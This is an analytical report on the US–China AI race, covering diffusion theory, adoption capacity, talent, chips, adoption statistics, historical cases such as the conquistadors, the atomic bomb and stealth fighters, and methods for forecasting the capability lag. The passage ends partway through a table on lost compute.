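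Part of this disagreement is about what power means. Kang's argument is strong if AI mostly requires buying huge numbers of chips, because the total size of the economy then matters, but Ding's measure is better if AI requires getting more output from each worker. Kang also argues against Ding by citing Ding's own figure that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity rather than from more labour or capital, which suggests that China is already good at absorbing technology.

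Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding points to a method that counts how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary, which helps to identify the technology but not the state that will win. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the harder objection that Ding doesn't specify beforehand what good skill infrastructure looks like. He concedes this, and says that the form of this infrastructure has changed from night lectures to university degrees while its function has stayed the same. But an observer who recognises good institutions only by their results can't use them to make predictions.

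Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's mechanism depends on people having to learn to apply a new technology. If AI agents can do much of the work of installing AI in a business, a shortage of trained engineers will matter less, and having the best agents will matter more. A lead in capability could then produce a lead in adoption, which Ding's historical cases give no reason to expect.

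### Whether China has a diffusion deficit

Ding sorts the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. For example, research spending by a country's top three firms counts as innovation, and links between businesses and universities count as diffusion. China's average rank is 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. Both countries therefore rank higher for inventing than for spreading inventions, but the gap is 33 places for China and 15 for the United States.

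For AI in particular, Ding counts universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. He thinks this count is a better measure of a country's ability to spread AI than its number of computer science graduates, because the quality of their training varies so much. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, compares China with the postwar Soviet Union, whose inventions led outsiders to overestimate its prospects.

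Most of this evidence is old, and all of it predates ChatGPT. The index of internet access and use that ranks China 83rd, 67 places below the United States, dates from 2017. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) repeats the argument that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and important kinds of industrial software.

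Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia rates China's position much higher, partly because of its factories. It argues that using AI in the physical world requires local governments that act on central guidance, state investors that fund applications, a deep domestic market, and large manufacturers willing to adopt humanoid robots and AI agents. A lead in language models doesn't create these conditions. Both the institute and Ding could be right, because the institute describes what Chinese manufacturers are now willing to do, while Ding's evidence concerns what Chinese firms had done some years earlier.

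*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, agrees with Ding that diffusion will probably decide who benefits most from AI, but finds it unclear which country is ahead. Its evidence for a Chinese lead is that China files more patents for AI applications in many industries. Ding rightly classes patents as a measure of innovation rather than diffusion, since a company can patent an application that nobody uses.

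### Horowitz and the cost of reorganising

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain which states and armed groups take up military innovations. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains, an adopter needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Rich states have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but requires little reorganisation, and poorer states look for alternatives such as alliances. If an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, flexible organisations are better placed to adopt it, so an established power can lose its advantage.

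Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, has a low financial requirement but a high organizational one. Almost any group can afford the weapon. But a group has to recruit and train people for attacks they won't survive, and its experienced fighters may find that their skills count for less. The theory therefore predicts that rigid groups will be slow to adopt the method even when they can easily afford it.

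To test this, Horowitz used a group's age as a measure of its rigidity, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that organisations become less flexible as they get older. His critics, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for research on international security, object that age doesn't fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. The choice matters because a young group with thousands of members and an old one with fifty could swap places in a ranking of flexibility. The theory therefore depends on a measure of flexibility chosen without looking at which groups adopted the method.

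With AI, the financial and organisational requirements apply at different stages. Training a frontier model costs so much that few countries can do it, but an army that downloads an open-weight model pays little for the weights. Its main difficulty is changing its procedures, its training and the way its officers make decisions. If Horowitz is right, a large American lead in models could produce only a small military lead, or none, over a rival whose forces reorganise faster.

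Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that theories built on aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons fit a technology as broad as AI. In *Engines of Power* (2023), they use electricity as their main case and argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly and after a long delay, largely by raising productivity elsewhere in the economy. In their view, this favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry, so an analyst should examine a country's companies before its army.

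Ding's working paper *The Best of Both Worlds?* measures how far civilian and military industries share research, technology, infrastructure and investment, and concludes that China is well behind the United States. Many people in Washington think instead that China has a decisive advantage in combining the two.

### Which national inputs are holding anyone back

People arguing about who will lead in AI often point to national stocks of talent, electricity, data and money. A large stock helps only if the input is a binding constraint, meaning that a country with more of that input and nothing else would soon build better models. Qian applied a similar test to several Chinese strengths, asking whether they would let China pull ahead if American developers slowed down.

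**Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. That loss of about 2.3% a year contradicts the idea of a mass return to China that a few famous returnees suggest. But the figure doesn't count students who would once have gone to America and now stay in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that their number is growing. The American pool could therefore shrink even if few researchers leave.

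The United States has a lot to lose if that happens, because researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of its top AI researchers in 2025. Recorded Future thinks the United States still has the advantage in attracting talent, but that this advantage is declining and could be weakened further by the country's treatment of international students. Ding calls it self-destructive to shut out Chinese students, who add to America's base of AI engineers.

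Chinese developers also employ few people. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of those at American labs. Epoch AI's figures for junior researchers show a much smaller gap, and senior pay may account for the rest. Qian adds that a shortage of compute leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas. Hiring more researchers would leave fewer chips for each, so talent probably isn't the binding constraint for China now, though over ten years it could become one for either country.

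**Electricity.** China's supply is about twice America's, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it. Qian also points out that China has less per person, but this is a weaker argument because a data centre needs spare grid capacity, whatever the local population. Electricity doesn't currently limit Chinese models. The shortage of advanced chips matters more, though cheap electricity offsets it a little by making less efficient Chinese chips easier to run. If China got enough chips, its power supply could become an advantage by letting it put them to work quickly.

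**Data.** Qian argues that Chinese and American developers pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet, even though some people expect China's surveillance system and huge online platforms to give its developers more training data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers and have little reason to share their text. If such private text were decisive, we would expect Tencent, which owns WeChat, to have China's best model, but the record-setting Chinese models have come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

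China's industry for post-training data is undeveloped, which somewhat limits the country's AI developers. However, they can buy much of this data, and they have obtained some of it through distillation.

**Capital.** Private investors put far more into American AI companies than into Chinese ones. Chinese public money partly offsets this gap. Recorded Future estimates that government-led funding in China exceeds spending by American federal and state governments combined. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes China as an "investor-state" that buys shares in companies through more than 2,000 government funds and has directed trillions of yuan to industries such as semiconductors and robots.

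Money spent on chip factories can't quickly help a startup that needs to rent chips this year. A lack of capital therefore probably limits smaller Chinese developers, though not giants such as ByteDance.

**State direction and private competition.** China's government has concentrated on adoption. Its "AI+" initiative calls for combining AI with every part of the economy, and local governments turn the central targets into their own instructions. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke says the official plan mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor chips because the government, while it understands the importance of both, puts more emphasis on adoption. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the latest five-year plan also promotes business use of cloud computing, whose slow adoption is one of the weaknesses Ding identified in 2023.

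State companies contribute much less to frontier research. Between 2021 and 2024, NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, accepted 228 papers with authors from Huawei and 197 with authors from Tencent, but only two from the state-owned China Telecom. Public institutions do contribute. Tsinghua University had authors on 643 papers, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Recorded Future considers almost certainly state-affiliated, had authors on 141. China's frontier models, like America's, come mainly from competing private companies, so the state's role is a poor explanation for the gap between the two countries' best models.

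Top-down direction could still speed up adoption, though local officials with targets may count installations that nobody uses. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks that if the policy succeeds, it could create huge growth but also speed up social unrest. Recorded Future says China's rules for public AI products delay their release but probably don't hold back frontier research.

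The shortage of advanced chips limits Chinese models more clearly than any of these inputs does. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found the same view among people who work in Chinese AI, who said training frontier models still relies largely on foreign chips.

### What the adoption figures measure

Some published figures put the United States ahead of China in AI use. The two main pairs of figures measure different things.

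| Source | Period | United States | China | Who counts as a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in THE Journal | First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | Working-age people, estimated from activity on Windows devices |
| National surveys, in China Innovation Watch | Late 2025 | 54.6% | 42.8% | US: working-age adults. China: people of any age who used it in the past six months |

The first pair has the advantage that one organisation, Microsoft, measured both countries in the same way. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), Microsoft starts from anonymous data on more than a billion Windows devices and adjusts for other devices. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in parts of China.

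That limitation could have a large effect. Microsoft's 15.4% corresponds to about 150 million of China's roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64. ThePrint's *China’s AI Push has scale. But substance?* reports an official Chinese count of 515 million users in June 2025, more than three times as many. For the United States, the survey figure is only about twice Microsoft's estimate, so Microsoft may miss a larger share of Chinese users than of American ones.

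The percentages in the second pair aren't comparable, because the Chinese one includes children and retired people in the population and the American one doesn't, so they don't support China Innovation Watch's conclusion that China is behind. If all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, the Chinese rate would be about 62%, above the American figure. Some of them are certainly younger or older, so the true rate is lower, but we can't tell from these numbers which country is ahead. China's total grew by 353 million during 2025, though three-quarters of that growth came in the first half.

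Ding's theory concerns how far firms have rebuilt their work around a technology, which neither pair of figures measures. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user in these figures. ThePrint notes that data on productive use in China is much less clear than data on the number of users. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to ask similar firms in both countries the same questions, including how many tasks they had handed to AI and whether output per worker had risen.

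Smaller countries lead both of them on Microsoft's measure. In the first half of 2025, Singapore was at 58.6%, Norway at 45.3% and Ireland, a member of the EU, at 41.7%. The Emirates rose from 59.4% in that period to 70.1% in early 2026. These countries show that a state can use frontier models widely without building them. But 70% of the Emirates' workforce is far fewer people than 31% of America's, and Ding's theory concerns states with large economies. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks. If a country rents most of its AI from abroad and uses it widely, a foreign government or company could interrupt much of its work.

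## Testing explanations against historical cases

Good data on AI leads go back less than four years, which is too short to show how long a structural lead can last. Older technologies have longer records, but anyone who already knows how the cases ended can pick ones that support almost any conclusion. Four rules make it harder to choose cases this way.

1. State the claim so that a case could contradict it. "Spying helps rivals" is too vague. "A rival that gets the leader's design will match it faster than the leader developed it" could turn out to be false.
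2. Choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every country that tried to build an atomic bomb, including those that gave up.
3. Record what the follower obtained (samples, drawings, machines or people) and what it had to work out for itself.
4. List the differences between the case and AI that could undo the inference, and say which way each one pushes.

### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world with only modest advantages in technology and strategy. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and two years later had overthrown the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who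 usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

Steel armour, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough to explain the Spanish conquests. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. In the Indian Ocean, some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did, although Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better.

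One commenter on the essay disputed that the technological gap in the Americas was modest, citing a military historian who puts indigenous American weapons thousands of years behind those of comparable societies in Europe and Asia. If the historian is right, Mexico and Peru show what a large technological lead can do, and only the Indian Ocean case involves a small one.

Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, who had taken an emperor hostage and ruled through him. The Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had no similar experience of Europeans.

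Local allies mattered at least as much. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been similar in size. An explanation therefore needs to cover how the Spaniards came to lead one part of Mexico against another and then rule both, more than how a few hundred men beat an empire. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' own feuds in the same way, and admits that diplomatic skill is only part of the answer.

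The main objection to his essay came from Matthew Barnett, who argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity, were the primary cause of both conquests. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, a small force would still have taken over a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. Barnett thought this misunderstood the effect of an epidemic, because a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and so may keep far less than a tenth of its strength.

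Kokotajlo also pointed out that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and won important allies before smallpox struck, and that the disease killed his allies too. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. But by his own chronology, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlán with heavy losses in 1520, and Cortés took the city only after smallpox had spread. The timing shows that disease didn't create Cortés's alliances, but he may still have needed it to win.

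His other reply was that Afonso had no help from disease, but Afonso captured ports and didn't try to conquer empires. None of the three cases shows a small force conquering an empire without an epidemic. A better example, which also came up in the discussion, is the British East India Company's victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757. The Company was heavily outnumbered, but the commander of the opposing army had agreed to change sides. This is further evidence that local allies matter.

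Some historians think "conquest" is the wrong word. One commenter, drawing on work by J. C. Sharman and others, argued that the Spaniards took over new and unpopular empires with local help, did much worse against the fragmented Maya, and controlled far less of the population than maps suggest. The Portuguese held the edges of the Indian Ocean and made little progress in China or Japan. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards' control was firm enough that Native Americans had no realistic chance of expelling them. That is a fair defence of the word, but a list of cases chosen by a rule would still have to include the failures.

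### Atomic weapons

The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The dates below come from *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 |
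| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | None listed |

No later country was as fast as the United States, although all of them knew a bomb was possible and could read much more about it. The table covers only programmes that succeeded, so it makes building a bomb look easier than it was. But few countries could spend as much as wartime America, and the slower times may reflect smaller budgets more than missing knowledge.

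The Soviet atomic bomb programme is the best test of how much a stolen design helps. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received them in the second half of 1945. His team had its own ideas but decided that copying the American bomb was safer.

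Espionage did save the Soviet bomb programme work. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, quotes the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, as writing in 1943 that the stolen material let his team skip many laborious phases. Fuchs's data and an official American report also gave the Soviets the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

But Khariton said his team still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, and he eventually needed several times that number. Casting the explosives without flaws and making them detonate at the same instant were especially difficult.

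MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of what weapons designers know is tacit, so a country that has only the design documents must partly reinvent the weapon. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, because the physicists thought the design would be simple once they had the fissile material. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a good background in physics took five years to become useful.

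Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Some of the designers they interviewed were fighting a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise that their judgement was irreplaceable. Livermore, a second American laboratory with access to Los Alamos's documents, failed in its first two tests in 1953, but it was deliberately trying a different core material rather than copying Los Alamos, so its failures are weak evidence that documents weren't enough. MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded.

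The Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, so the four years don't measure how long it took to recover tacit knowledge. Britain fits the theory even less well. British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and brought back experience that documents leave out, yet Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Priority and resources probably mattered more than documents or experience.

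Pakistan is a cleaner test if the news reports cited in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* are true. According to those reports, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis says the gift hardly sped up Pakistan's programme. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failures but probably doesn't stop it.

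China also started slowly but then sped up. It tested a hydrogen bomb three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States had taken seven. By then China had its own designers and factories, so it could quickly use the knowledge that such a bomb was possible.

### Soviet chips

The Soviet Union used the same approach with computer chips and did much worse. AI Under Heaven recounts a story from the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War*, in which an official gave Soviet engineers a smuggled Texas-made chip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that this policy left the country permanently in second place and dependent on other people's inventions.

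The difference between bombs and chips helps explain why. An atomic bomb built to a four-year-old design could still destroy a city, but a four-year-old chip was out of date because the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. If a copy took five years to reach production, the leader's newest chips would have nearly six times as many transistors as the copy. Copying can therefore end a lead if the follower only needs to reach a fixed threshold, but it has to be very fast to keep up with a moving frontier.

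AI has both kinds of contest. A developer selling a coding assistant competes with the latest models, while a group that wants to break into a particular network needs only a model capable of doing so.

Still, the Soviet failure doesn't show that copying was the mistake. The Soviet Union also had central planning, a small civilian market for electronics and limited access to Western manufacturing equipment, and original Soviet designs might have failed for the same reasons. Japanese companies also began with American chip technology, much of it under licence, and by the mid-1980s they led in memory chips. Anyone who studied every country that started by copying American chips would have to include Japan, and would reach a much less gloomy conclusion than Miller's example suggests.

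The comparison also appeals to people in Chinese AI. AI Under Heaven quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warning in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Japan's record suggests that a follower can copy first and become original later, though it doesn't show how often this works.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

The most careful comparison is *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), which compares Germany's imitation of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, with China's imitation of the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Gilli and Gilli chose cases that should favour the usual theory, in which globalisation and spying make copying easier. If that theory were right, China should have caught up faster than Germany.

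China had far better access to its rival's secrets than Germany did. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia, Israel and Western companies also supplied China with technology. Germany made little use of British technology, and its navy ignored early intelligence about *Dreadnought* and held back its own research on turbines.

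Germany nevertheless matched *Dreadnought* in three to five years, and surpassed it in some respects, such as armour and fire control. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about 20 years after the programme began, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22. The Americans had also taken about 20 years to develop the F-22, so China's access seems to have saved it very little time. It may have saved more money than Gilli and Gilli suggest. They put China's cost advantage at 14% to 20%, but the unit prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16% to 30%.

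Their explanation is that weapons have become too complex to copy from designs. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so no single defector could explain how to build it. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but in late 2018 three of the four J-20s at its main air show flew with Russian engines.

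The United States has had trouble reproducing even its own military technology. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the Air Force commissioned a study that estimated restarting it would cost about $10 billion. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to remake a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records existed and most of the people who had made it were gone.

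Besides complexity, the two cases differ in the strength of the follower's industry. The German steelmaker Krupp already made better armour than its British competitors, and Germany's chemical industry was superior to Britain's. China had no comparable strength in jet engines. Germany may have caught up quickly because its industry was nearly as good as Britain's, regardless of how complex the ship was.

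Japan helps separate these explanations, because it tried both kinds of weapon. By 1912–13 it had battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s it was a leader in high technology and had American help, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. This supports Gilli and Gilli's explanation, since a weak industrial base can't account for the F-2's shortcomings.

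The political scientist Robert Farley agrees with Gilli and Gilli about the most demanding weapons. But in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he objects that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is far easier to master. He also thinks the battleship *Dreadnought* is a poor comparison with stealth because it mostly combined existing technologies. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the American lead in stealth had lasted even though its principles had been public for years. This answers the suggestion that secrecy protected stealth, but it leaves open how many other technologies are as hard to copy.

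Imitation has also helped China a great deal. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits the Chinese military's progress mostly to its strategy of absorbing foreign technology. Testimony in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes better Chinese weapons to foreign technology combined with improved domestic manufacturing. Both accounts are compatible with a remaining gap at the top, as in Gan's model.

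Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in early 2019, so "not matched after 20 years" describes the J-20 as it was then. CNAS (2019) already warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology.

### The cases side by side

The last column counts a lead as structural if the rival stayed behind despite having samples or designs.

| Case | Time to match | Channel of copying | Artefact or structure |
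|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in Mexico and Peru | Not before the conquests were over | Little opportunity to copy | Both: weapons and horses, with experience and allies |
| Portugal in the Indian Ocean | Not by 1513 | Rivals already had cannon | Mostly structure: experience, with better ships |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years | Drawings and descriptions from spies | Artefact, though ending the lead took a huge industrial effort |
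| Soviet chips | Never, in Miller's account | Smuggled chips | Structure |
| German battleships | 3–5 years | Limited; mainly Germany's own industry | Artefact |
| Chinese stealth fighter | Not by 2019, about 20 years after the start | Stolen designs, a wreck, foreign help | Structure |

How a follower copied a technology is a poor guide to how long the copying took. Germany caught up quickly with little access to British secrets, while China took decades despite enormous access. The strength of the follower's own industry and the difficulty of the product seem to matter more, but six cases that different people chose for different reasons can't establish a general law.

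### What carries over to AI

AI weights are easier to copy than anything in the table. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* repeats MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that can be stored and copied in forms such as computer files. A bomb design fits this definition, but the bomb still has to be built, whereas a file of weights is the finished product. A thief with enough chips could match the leader's current model almost immediately, so we can't use the Soviet Union's four years or China's 20 to estimate how long it would take to get a stolen model running.

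The weights don't include the training data, the training software or the experience of choosing which experiments to run. A thief who wants to build the next model is therefore in a position more like Khariton's, and has the earlier product but still has much of the work to do. The thief has some advantages that Khariton lacked, since a stolen model can help write code and generate training data.

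Followers can also learn from an AI model without stealing it, by training their own models on its outputs (distillation). None of the historical cases has an equivalent; nobody could learn to build an atomic bomb by watching one explode, for example. The historical cases therefore probably make AI leads look more durable than they are.

Tacit knowledge may also protect AI leads for less time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that only a few skilled technicians could get to work at first. Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Open-source training software may similarly reduce the need for AI know-how, though it would help followers most with older methods.

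Durations are the least transferable part of these histories. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider the early Cold War the closest historical parallel to AI, but they also imagine AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and a four-year lag would mean something quite different from what it did in 1949. The ratio of the follower's development time to the leader's transfers better. The Soviet Union needed four years for a bomb that had taken the Americans three, and China needed about as long for its stealth fighter as the Americans had for theirs. To calculate the same ratio for AI, we would need to know when each developer began work on a method, which developers rarely disclose.

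Gilli and Gilli expected imitation to get harder as software became more complex. That hasn't held for AI models so far. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, without access to its design. In this respect, models resemble battleships, which rivals could match with knowledge and industry they largely already had. The machines that make advanced chips are more like stealth fighters, because they depend on many specialised parts and on experience that few organisations have. The analogy therefore supports a structural explanation for leads in chipmaking more strongly than for leads in models.

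The most serious problem with historical analogies is that people remember extreme cases. Suppose 100 small expeditions set out to conquer empires and five succeed. If the history books describe all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, a reader who counts the cases will conclude that such expeditions succeed half the time.

Kokotajlo considered this problem and argued that three such conquerors from one small region and period can't be a coincidence. He also said he had predicted a third example before he found Afonso. This is better than choosing three cases he already knew, but he was looking for another success, so finding one is little evidence of how often such attempts failed. The cases also aren't independent if Pizarro learned from Cortés.

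One good case, however unusual, is enough to show that a small force can sometimes defeat a much larger society. The selection effect therefore doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's claim that this is "occasionally possible", at least where the society is divided and the newcomers find allies. But we can't use his cases to estimate how likely it is, or to determine whether a technological lead of a given size would be enough.

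The finding that a design is worth much less without the ability to use it is better supported, because it holds across bombs, warheads and aircraft, and because the United States has had the same trouble with its own products. For AI, it implies that stealing one model would end the leader's advantage in that model but not necessarily in the next. The historical pattern would have failed for AI if a developer with plenty of chips obtained a leading model's weights and then kept pace for several generations without copying again.

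## Forecasting how a lead will change

Older technologies are a poor guide to how long an AI lead will last, so forecasters mostly work from the few years of data on AI itself. They use four methods, listed from simplest to most complex.

| Method | What the forecaster assumes | Forecast for the US–China gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | Whatever has kept the gap steady will continue | About seven months |
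| Trend lines | Each side keeps its recent pace | China overtakes in late 2027 on one index and never on another |
| Compute ratio | Capability follows effective compute | 3–6 months if China pools its chips; perhaps 9–11 if it loses rented and smuggled ones |
| Research automation | AI speeds up AI research, and helps the leader more | A growing gap of no agreed size |

### Repeating the current lag

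The simplest forecast is that China will stay as far behind as it has been. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, so a capability that American models reach in January should appear in a Chinese model in August. This works as long as the compute ratio and the speed of copying don't change much.

The forecast date for a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos depends on the starting point. Adding seven months to the announcement of Mythos gives 7 November 2026. Counting from mid-May, when Epoch's trend line for public American models reached the same level, gives mid-December. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, so counting from mid-May could give any date from mid-September 2026 to mid-July 2027. 80,000 Hours wrote in late 2026 that a Chinese equivalent was probably still months away.

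In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It thought the gap might even widen, because American developers would soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. Eight months later, most estimates of the lag are still six to seven months. A more complicated forecasting method is worth using only if it is more accurate than this forecast.

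### Extending trend lines

A forecaster who expects the gap to change can fit a line to each side's scores and extend both. If the follower is improving faster, the lines cross after

time to crossover = score gap / (follower's pace − leader's pace)

The result is very sensitive because it divides by the small difference between two uncertain growth rates. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was 5.2 ECI points behind the best American model, and the American frontier was rising by 14 points a year. The Chinese record had risen by about 11 points a year over the previous 18 months, and at that pace it would never catch up. But since January it had risen at a rate of nearly 20 points a year, and at that pace it would catch up in about mid-2027.

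The choice of index matters just as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines from July projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 (or early 2027, according to the same article's closing notes) and that Moonshot would pass Anthropic in February 2027. On the ECI, the national lines never cross. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on that index, or 18 without Mythos, while Moonshot was gaining 13.8, so Moonshot was falling further behind Anthropic.

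The Artificial Analysis index's emphasis on agent tasks and short coding problems explains the disagreement better than the ceiling on its scores does. A follower can easily identify such tasks and practise them with reinforcement learning. The ceiling can't explain the disagreement, because it doesn't change the order of the models, and scaling01 still found faster Chinese progress after converting the scores to log odds.

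Neither predicted crossover is due yet, but the standings have moved away from both. Kimi K3 came third on the index in July, but by late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis changed its method between those dates, and Chinese models do slightly worse on the tests it added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. We therefore can't use the July and November scores to calculate how much the gap grew.

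Still, the new method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kimi K3 was also first on Arena's web-page ranking in July, and by late November American models held the top eight places there. That ranking is based on users' votes, so Artificial Analysis's changes don't affect it. scaling01 had also said that Google was already behind the Chinese developers and trending poorly. Four months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's general ranking.

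Moonshot would have to make up 18 points in about three months to pass Anthropic in February, which looks very unlikely. The ECI forecast has done better so far, since no Chinese model had come close to the American frontier as of Epoch's September table. But because the forecast is that the lines never cross, later results can disprove it but can't confirm it.

The trend lines went wrong partly because they left out unreleased models. scaling01 suspected this at the time, and argued that nobody would be talking about China catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released their next models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also noted that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 could restore some of the lead, a caveat that has proved much more accurate than the headline.

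### Calculating the lag from compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% and China 15%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. But a capability lead depends on how much compute a single project has. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

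In the group's scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and eventually has 10% of the world's compute in one national project. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, or only 1.5 to 2 times as much. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, the formula for converting a compute ratio into time gives a lag of three to five months, close to the three to six months that the group forecast through 2028.

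The lag in late 2026 was at or just above the top of that range, but it came about differently than predicted. The Chinese models that set records on the ECI in 2026 came from separate companies, which had far less compute than the top American labs and stayed close largely by learning from them. So although the forecast was nearly right, the result doesn't confirm the reasoning behind it.

The same formula can test the claim that China may fall nine months behind. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The table shows how much the lag would eventually grow if Chinese developers lost this compute.

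| Chips lost | Added lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Added lag if it grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
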